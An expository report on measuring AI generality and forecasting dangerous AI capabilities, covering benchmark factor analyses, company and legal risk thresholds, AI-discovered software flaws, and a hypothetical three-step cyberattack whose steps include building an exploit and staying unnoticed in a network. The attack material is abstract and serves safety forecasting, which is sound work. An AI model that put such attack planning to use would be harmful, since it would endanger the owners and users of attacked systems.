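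On the letter series, most people were more general than most of the programs. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capabilities, 11 to 12, and could continue some difficult series, but they failed simple series that followed a different kind of pattern. On the picture test, people were the most general group. People and macaques both did consistently well on the easiest pictures, but none of the neural networks did.

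People aren't always more general than algorithms. In the test with the Good and Evil objects, people and the Q-learning algorithm had scored about equally, but Q-learning was more general. It was general only across the situations in that small world, so a measure of generality can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks.

The measure was also useful for checking an assumption behind the odor test. Rats' success declined only slightly as the number of odors grew, so there was no clear memory limit to measure. Yet the test is usually scored by counting a rat's correct choices before its first error, as though its memory worked perfectly up to some limit and then failed.

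In several of the tests, capability and generality were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.03 for the mazes and 0.13 for the orangutans. The picture test was the exception, with a correlation of 0.92, but its narrow range of difficulty may have caused that. All the machines in these comparisons date from 2021 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current language models.

### A general factor across AI systems

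Psychologists have long studied generality through correlations between test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general ability, g, underlies them all. To look for such a factor, researchers find the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variance between subjects. In people, this sum typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

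Two early studies disagreed about the number of abilities in language models. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analyzed 591 and found a single factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. Most newer analyses also find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

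Some of this correlation comes from the passage of time. Models from 2025 are better than models from 2019 at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks that cover both years will correlate. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large.

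Model size explains another part of the correlation between tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the scores of downloadable models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. A standard factor analysis of the same scores gave one large factor with 72% of the shared variance, and Kearns considers this factor a stand-in for size. In a statistical model that included size and used a logistic curve, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. But the shares were almost the same when the model kept the logistic curve and left out size, so the large factor seems to have split mainly because of the curve.

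In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, though many of these are modified versions or mixtures of a few originals. They settled on a structure with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. They found that larger models do better overall, but progress on one benchmark sometimes goes with worse results on another.

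The factor may be weakening as models specialize. Krakauer found that its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group has only four models, so this evidence is at best suggestive.

Krakauer also looked at the correlations between the five benchmarks after removing the general factor. They were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the factor, so what is left of each model's scores has to add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to be about −1/4 whatever the models are like. The negative average is therefore not evidence of specialization. The pairs that stayed positive, such as competition mathematics and expert science questions, are more informative.

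Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the largest component of its benchmark data explains about half the variance. A much smaller component, of borderline significance, distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

In the same analysis, Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's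 work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

#### Why a shared factor doesn't make a model general

A factor describes differences between models, so it leaves out whatever they have in common. Suppose three models score 50%, 65% and 80% on writing essays, 40%, 60% and 80% on programming, and 2%, 3% and 4% on reading hand-drawn maps. The three sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor accounts for all the variance, even though the best model can hardly read a map. A difficulty scale fitted to these models' results would also hide this shared weakness.

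*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for a set of AI systems and finds that their profiles have a similar shape and differ mainly in overall level. Language, factual memory and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning and keeping track of hidden objects were among the weakest. A factor analysis would summarize such models well but miss the unevenness within each one.

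Conversely, in the maze test no factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variance among the 496 people, but some of them were very general by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure. The researchers add that a factor depends on the pool of systems, which anyone can change by adding many copies of a specialized system.

### Do abilities cluster in animals?

Animal researchers have a similar dispute. Burden cites a 2017 review by Judith Burkart and colleagues, who argue that one general factor explains differences between individuals of the same species and another explains differences between species. He also cites a 2020 analysis by Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues, who consider the evidence for a general factor within animal species weak. The data are hard to work with because studies usually test few animals on a narrow range of tasks, and researchers often leave out very easy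 and very hard tasks, which don't distinguish between individuals.

Critics also object to assuming that abilities occur together in other species because they seem to in humans. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, summarizes a review of 40 years of research that Juliane Bräuer and Natalie Uomini led. In their account, chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows are each highly sophisticated in one area but poor in others that researchers generally believe to be linked. Bräuer and Uomini attribute this to each species' adaptation to its whole environment, and want researchers to study the skills that matter to a species instead of scoring it against people.

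The two sides are partly answering different questions. Crows as a species could be excellent with tools and poor at reading social cues, while the individual crows that did best with tools also did best with social cues. Crows would then show a general factor even though the typical crow's abilities were uneven, as with the three models that couldn't read maps. So the three species are good evidence against assuming that abilities come in a human-like package, but they can't show whether individuals within a species differ along a general factor. They also can't show how common such unevenness is, because the reviewers picked them as examples.

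### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. They point out that models' rankings on the ARC puzzles differ a good deal from their rankings by human preference, so a test of "intelligence" doesn't reliably identify the models people find most useful. They separate three assumptions behind such tests: that a system should do many things well, that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. In their view, evaluation needs only the first.

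An evaluator can measure breadth without deciding whether intelligence exists. Even if the general factor in AI results came from contingent facts about the world, a model that succeeded at many kinds of tasks would be just as useful.

Their measure is less convincing. They first define generality as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks, then argue, correctly, that an average can't distinguish a model that fails only hard tasks from one that fails only trivial ones. To distinguish them, they use spread, citing Hernández-Orallo's group, but their formula differs from the group's 2021 formula. Theirs measures how far a model's successes lie from the average difficulty of those successes, so even a flawless model has some spread. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 3 gets a spread of 1.5, and one that solves everything up to difficulty 6 gets 4.2, so the better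 model looks less general. The 2021 formula gives both models a spread of zero.

A more basic weakness is that the evaluator has to choose the distribution of tasks. If a model succeeds at 90% of office tasks and 10% of workshop tasks, its average is 82% when nine tasks in ten come from offices, and 18% when nine in ten come from workshops. Sorting the tasks by difficulty doesn't remove the problem, because each point on the characteristic curve is still an average over the tasks the evaluator included at that level of difficulty.

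Dhar and colleagues require only that the sample of tasks be diverse and representative at the time of the evaluation. Evaluators can update the sample as the uses of AI change, which is an advantage over a fixed list of tasks that supposedly stand for intelligence. Dhar and colleagues also prove that testing on more tasks makes the estimate more precise, provided the tasks are drawn independently from the chosen distribution. But testing a model on a thousand office tasks would give a very precise estimate of its performance in offices and no information about its performance in workshops.

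## Forecasting dangerous capabilities

A model that fails at most kinds of work can still be dangerous if it is good at something that can cause severe harm. Someone forecasting danger therefore has to predict a particular outcome, not general progress, and define it precisely enough that people could later agree on whether it had happened. The forecaster also needs a difficulty scale that extends beyond today's systems, a trend showing how fast systems are moving along it, and evidence linking a position on the scale to the outcome.

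Public data for such forecasts are thin. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones but ended up auditing the data. In a sample of 62 AI systems, only seven had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon. METR's time-horizon program supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, so an error in its tasks would affect most of the record.

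Costa also estimated how much METR's switch to a new task suite stretched the time-horizon scale. Among seven systems measured on both suites, a doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, though with so few systems the true figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6.

### Thresholds in company frameworks and laws

Company frameworks often define dangerous capabilities by reference to people. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats. The framework's "High" threshold for cybersecurity is criterion-referenced. It includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, without specifying a human skill level.

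California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines the two approaches. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the damage a single incident could cause, set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. But the incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating a biological weapon. Large developers must set and publish their own capability thresholds.

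The European Union's AI Act compares AI models with one another. It applies extra rules to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A regulator can check that number before anyone has tested the model, but it measures what went into the model and is only loosely related to harm.

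"Expert-level" is an easy term to understand, but expert-level capability is hard to forecast because experts differ and a model can surpass all of them at one part of a job while failing at another. Evaluators can more easily test how much a model helps novices, by comparing those who have the model with those who don't. But they can run that experiment only once the model exists, so forecasters still need another scale to predict its result.

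### When human difficulty misleads

AI models can quickly and cheaply do some harmful work that takes people a long time. Suppose a specialist would need a year to read all the code of a large program in search of security flaws. Hundreds of copies of a model could each read a different part and finish overnight. METR's method would treat this as many short tasks, because people could also split it up. The search could therefore become thousands of times cheaper without any increase in models' time horizons.

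Steps that are easy for people can also be hard for models. An experienced person may need only a few minutes to decide whether a plan is worth pursuing, but models were weakest at judgment in METR's latest tests. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A step that requires judgment can hold back a whole plan even though it looks trivial on a scale of human difficulty.

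A forecaster who ranks steps by human difficulty will predict that AI can do the code search later than it actually can, and the judgment earlier. Whether the overall forecast is too early or too late depends on which step limits the system.

### Software flaws and the harm they cause

Recent figures on software flaws show how much an AI capability can differ from the harm it might cause. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by November 13. Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

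Attackers had exploited about 1.4% of the 2026 flaws, and VulnCheck considers that share stable. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a similar share in July for flaws found by AI. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was, for now, helping people research flaws more than exploit them.

Even if the share is stable, attackers may be exploiting many more flaws. If they also exploited 1.4% of the flaws published in 2025, the number of exploited flaws rose from under 700 to 1,363. The share is also incomplete, because attackers need time to exploit new flaws. The median delay between a flaw's publication and its exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025, and many of the flaws published this fall are less than 80 days old.

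The share of published software flaws that attackers exploit is a doubtful measure. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such flaws, omits this ratio by design. More organizations can now issue official identifiers for flaws. This raises the number published without giving attackers anything new, so the share could fall even as the danger grows.

Counts of exploited flaws also vary widely, since each source has its own rules about what to include:

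| Source of the count | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Google | January to August | 141 |
| Zero Day Clock | First eight months | 674 |
| VulnCheck | January to mid-November | 1,363 |

A forecast that "attackers will exploit 500 flaws" could be right or wrong depending on whose count is used. Trends within one source are more useful. Greig (2026) reports in the news site The Record that Google's count for all of 2025 was 127, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Over the same eight months, the number of flaws published each month doubled.

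Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers making faster use of flaws already public, not to a surge in previously unknown ones. Greig describes a flaw that an AI research agent found on its own. One group was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more followed within a week. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

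Finding a flaw can also prevent harm, if the software's owner fixes it before anyone exploits it. An exploited flaw may affect one small firm or thousands of large ones. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams should consider evidence of exploitation, exposure and the effect on the business as well as severity scores.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA adopted a similar approach for federal agencies in June 2026. According to KIberblick, CISA's directive sets repair deadlines based on four factors: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the worst case, the agency has three days to make the repair. The skill a person would need to find the flaw does not affect the deadline.

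### Measuring danger by its outcomes

A forecaster can use outcomes as the unit instead of difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a threat into steps and estimates how often someone starts the sequence, how likely it is to succeed, and how much harm results. In a simple version:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

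Suppose AI changes the figures for one kind of attack as follows:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 4% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $120 million |

Expected harm rose sixfold, but a capability test would have measured only the doubling in the chance of success. Cost per success is another useful unit. If an attempt costs $500 and succeeds 2% of the time, each success costs $25,000 on average. If AI lowers the cost of an attempt to $50 and raises the success rate to 4%, each success costs $1,250. These units don't depend on human difficulty, and they can show danger long before a system succeeds half the time.

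*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method in nine models of cyberattacks. Human experts, and language models acting as experts, estimated how scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks would change each factor. The human experts used the Delphi method, in which people give estimates and revise them after seeing the group's answers. The main weakness is that the link from benchmark to harm still depends on judgment, but the estimates are numerical, so people can later compare them with records of actual attacks.

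### A threat with three steps

Zhou and colleagues compare the demands of single test items with a model's abilities. A forecaster could do the same for each step of a threat, and also estimate how fast each ability is improving.

The table describes a hypothetical attack with three steps, all of which must succeed. For each step, it lists only the ability in which the model falls furthest short of what the step requires or, if it falls short in none, has the smallest margin. The levels and yearly gains are invented, and they assume rubrics with levels above the current maximum.

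| Step | Level required | Model's level in January 2027 | Gain per year | Model reaches required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw in a large program | 5.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | Already |
| Turn the flaw into a working attack | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | January 2028 |
| Stay unnoticed in a network for a month | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | July 2029 |

Staying unnoticed is the limiting step. The model is one level short at both staying unnoticed and building the attack, but it is improving more than twice as fast at building the attack.

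Reaching the required level means a 50% chance of success at that step. To get the chance of completing the whole attack, we can use the logistic curve with a steepness of 2 and multiply the results, assuming that success at one step doesn't affect the next:

| | January 2027 | January 2028 | July 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 73% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| Build the attack | 12% | 50% | 95% |
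| Stay unnoticed | 12% | 23% | 50% |
| Complete all three | 1% | 11% | 48% |

An official who asks when the model will succeed half the time will be given a date of around August 2029, but the model will already succeed in about one of every hundred attempts in January 2027. If attempts take few resources and a failed one does the attacker little harm, the danger starts more than two years before the 50% date.

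Suppose we forecast from human time instead. The model has a time horizon of 40 hours in January 2027, and the horizon doubles every four months.

| Step | Time for a human expert | Horizon reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 640 hours | May 2028 |
| Build the attack | 80 hours | May 2027 |
| Stay unnoticed | 20 hours | Already |

The human-time forecast is 14 months earlier and has the wrong limiting step. Someone relying on it would watch for models that can find flaws, which this model can already do, and would see no need to test whether models can stay unnoticed. The error in the date could easily go the other way. If the model were gaining two levels a year at staying unnoticed, building the attack would become the limiting step, and the human-time forecast would be four months late.

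The demand-based forecast is only as accurate as the yearly gains it assumes. If the gain at the limiting step were 0.2 levels a year instead of 0.4, the model would reach the required level in January 2032. At 0.6 it would do so in September 2028. Progress may also speed up, as EconoTimes reports it did at Anthropic. Doubling every gain in the example would bring the date forward to April 2028.

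The demand levels are uncertain too. Zhou and colleagues tested their predictions on individual questions, not on long attacks in which a system has to recover from its own mistakes. A forecaster should therefore check the demand levels against results on simulated versions of each step before trusting a forecast date.

### Predicting strong models from weaker ones

Estimates of yearly gains have to come from existing models. Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's performance to its training compute, but they apply only within a family of models trained in the same way. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to combine families. They replaced compute with a few general ability scores, which they extracted from standard benchmarks:

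log-odds of success on a difficult task = β · S + α

S is the list of a model's ability scores, β is the list of their weights, and α is a constant. Within a model family, the scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, at a rate that differs between families. Three scores accounted for about 97% of the variation in benchmark results among 77 models from 21 families.

Suppose ability is measured by a single score, and models scoring 1, 2 and 3 succeed at a task 1.8%, 4.7% and 12% of the time. Their log-odds of success are −4, −3 and −2, which form a straight line when plotted against score. Extending the line predicts a success rate of 50% (log-odds of 0) for a model scoring 5, and 88% for a model scoring 7. On a graph of success rate against score, the ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though log-odds rose steadily with score throughout.

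Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting the formula to weaker models and predicting the results of stronger ones. The formula predicted several abilities that earlier researchers had described as emerging without warning, such as unscrambling words, much better than compute alone did. It also predicted GPT-4's scores as an agent from clearly weaker models, though very few models were strong enough to serve as test cases.

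The best evidence in "Observational Scaling Laws" comes from predictions about models that did not yet exist. The paper published its formulas in May 2024, and their predictions held up that September in a check against 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B. But four months is a short test, and it ended just as the first reasoning models were arriving.

Like other methods based on AI results, this one cannot extrapolate to a dangerous task that every existing model always fails. The formula predicts what a model with given scores will be able to do, but not when such a model will appear.

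Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting the benchmark scores that the best models would reach by a given date. Some methods used release date or training compute to predict the score directly. Others used them to predict a general measure of capability first, and then predicted the score from that measure. The measure was either the main statistical factor in benchmark results or a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

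Thirty-eight models were sorted by release date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the earliest group and used to predict the next. That group was then added to the data, and the process was repeated. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the best models, in percentage points.

| General measure of capability | Predicting from training compute | Predicting from release date |
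|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Main factor in benchmark results | 10.5 | 8.2 |

A general measure of capability improved forecasts that started from release dates. The measure based on AI results did somewhat better than the one based on people's votes, but few models were good enough to count, and some test periods lasted only two months.

Pimpale and colleagues chose the Chatbot Arena rating for their own forecasts because it was available for nearly all the leading models. They predicted that the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, by January 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best systems when it was released in November 2025. The forecast was about six points too high, slightly less than the method's typical error.

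Elicitation made more difference than the choice of measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with Pimpale and colleagues' simple software and 62% with the best public software. They estimated that models would reach 90% in January 2028 with the simple software and in March 2026 with the best software. Their forecasts also had wide ranges, with the 95% interval for matching human experts at machine-learning research tasks running from August 2025 to May 2033.

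### Predicting rare behavior

Even a model with a known success rate can behave in ways that no test has shown, because it receives far more requests after release than evaluators can try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict such behaviors from small tests. They estimate the probability that a request will produce harmful output, rather than only recording whether it did. This probability can be above zero even if the model refused every time it was tested.

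The highest probability in a set of requests grows as the set gets larger, since a larger set is more likely to contain an unusually effective request. Jones and colleagues found that this growth often follows a power law:

−ln(highest probability) = c × n^(−k)

Here n is the number of requests, and c and k are constants estimated from the test. Suppose the most effective of 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of producing harmful output, and the most effective of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The value of −ln(probability) falls by a quarter, so we expect it to fall by another quarter each time the number of requests increases tenfold.

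| Requests | −ln(highest probability) | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (predicted) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (predicted) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

In practice, the method fits the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. When it used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the main tests of the most effective request, it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

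The method does not use human difficulty, but it is narrower than the other forecasts because it predicts only how an existing model will respond to more requests of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kind of request changes, and real attackers change their requests when a model refuses them.

### Why forecasts still need a human reference

AI adds to a risk only if it enables harm that people couldn't already cause as easily. A model that explains something anyone can find in a library may score well on a test of dangerous knowledge without making the world more dangerous. To estimate how much risk a model adds, a forecaster has to know what people can do without it.

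The limiting step also depends on who uses the model. In the three-step attack, the model has to do every step itself, and the forecast is July 2029. An experienced criminal who already knows how to stay unnoticed would need the same model's help with only the other two steps. Building the attack would then be the limiting step, and the forecast would move to January 2028. A novice who can do none of the steps would still have to wait until July 2029. Forecasters would need information about the users to distinguish these cases, whatever scale of machine difficulty they used.

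The strongest argument for thresholds such as "help to a novice" is that they describe who would gain a dangerous ability, which a government needs to know when deciding how to respond. Officials also have to understand a threshold well enough to defend it in public. A minister can easily justify action by saying "a person with a science degree could now do this", but would need to explain at length what "the model has reached level 6 in applied science" means.

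The human reference needs a date as well as a description. If novices already have last year's model, next year's may seem to add little. A series of these small gains could greatly increase what novices can do without any single gain crossing the threshold. OpenAI's framework addresses this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

A threshold can refer to people without ranking tasks by human difficulty. In the example, the forecaster used demand levels to predict when the model would manage each step, then used knowledge of the attackers to decide which steps mattered.

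### Testing forecasts on later models

The best way to choose between human and machine scales is to back-test them. An evaluator picks a past date, fits each method using only information available then, and predicts how later models will do on the same tasks. The evaluator must also fix the human times and demand ratings before the later results come in, and elicit every model's capabilities equally thoroughly so that a change in the prompts doesn't look like a failure of the scale.

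The forecasts should be probabilities, and the evaluator should grade them with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters score best on average by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is one such rule. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. If a forecaster believes the chance of success is 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting either 10% or 50% gives 0.25.

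We can score the invented forecasts for January 2027 this way. The human-time forecast uses a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 2/3. Suppose the model finds the flaw but fails at the other two steps.

| Step | Result | Forecast from human time | Forecast from demand levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Success | 14% | 73% |
| Build the attack | Failure | 39% | 12% |
| Stay unnoticed | Failure | 61% | 12% |
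| Average Brier score | | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Guessing 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so in this example the human order gave worse forecasts than having no information. The results are invented, and a real comparison would need hundreds of results from several later models and many kinds of task.

For rare disasters, the logarithmic score, −ln(the probability given to what happened), is more informative than the Brier score. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it a 10% chance gets 0.81. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, which better reflect how much more seriously the second forecaster took the danger.

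Many published trends have never been tested this way. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) argued that a plateau was a highly plausible alternative to continued exponential growth. It judged its curves by how well they fit existing data, as METR had done with its trend, and called for comparisons of actual forecasts. Time horizons have since kept growing, to about a working week by November, which is evidence against the plateau.

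In January, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, measured in human time. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The result is about a working week, or 40 hours, which is near the top of her range. This is only one result, and METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but her median was too low, and underestimating capability is the error that matters most for safety.

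Methods based on AI results can also underestimate models when developers change how they build them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used AI judges to estimate models' capabilities from their answers on benchmarks that had become too easy. Judges that relied on experience from before reasoning models underestimated the reasoning models. A back-test should therefore include at least one such change, because accuracy during steady progress does not show that a method works under other conditions.

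None of these studies compares human times with demand ratings as predictors of how the same later models perform on the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues predicted results on new benchmarks, but only for models they had already tested. Ruan and colleagues predicted results for later models but did not use human times. METR's public data already include human times and the results of successive models, so someone could add demand ratings to those tasks and run the comparison now.
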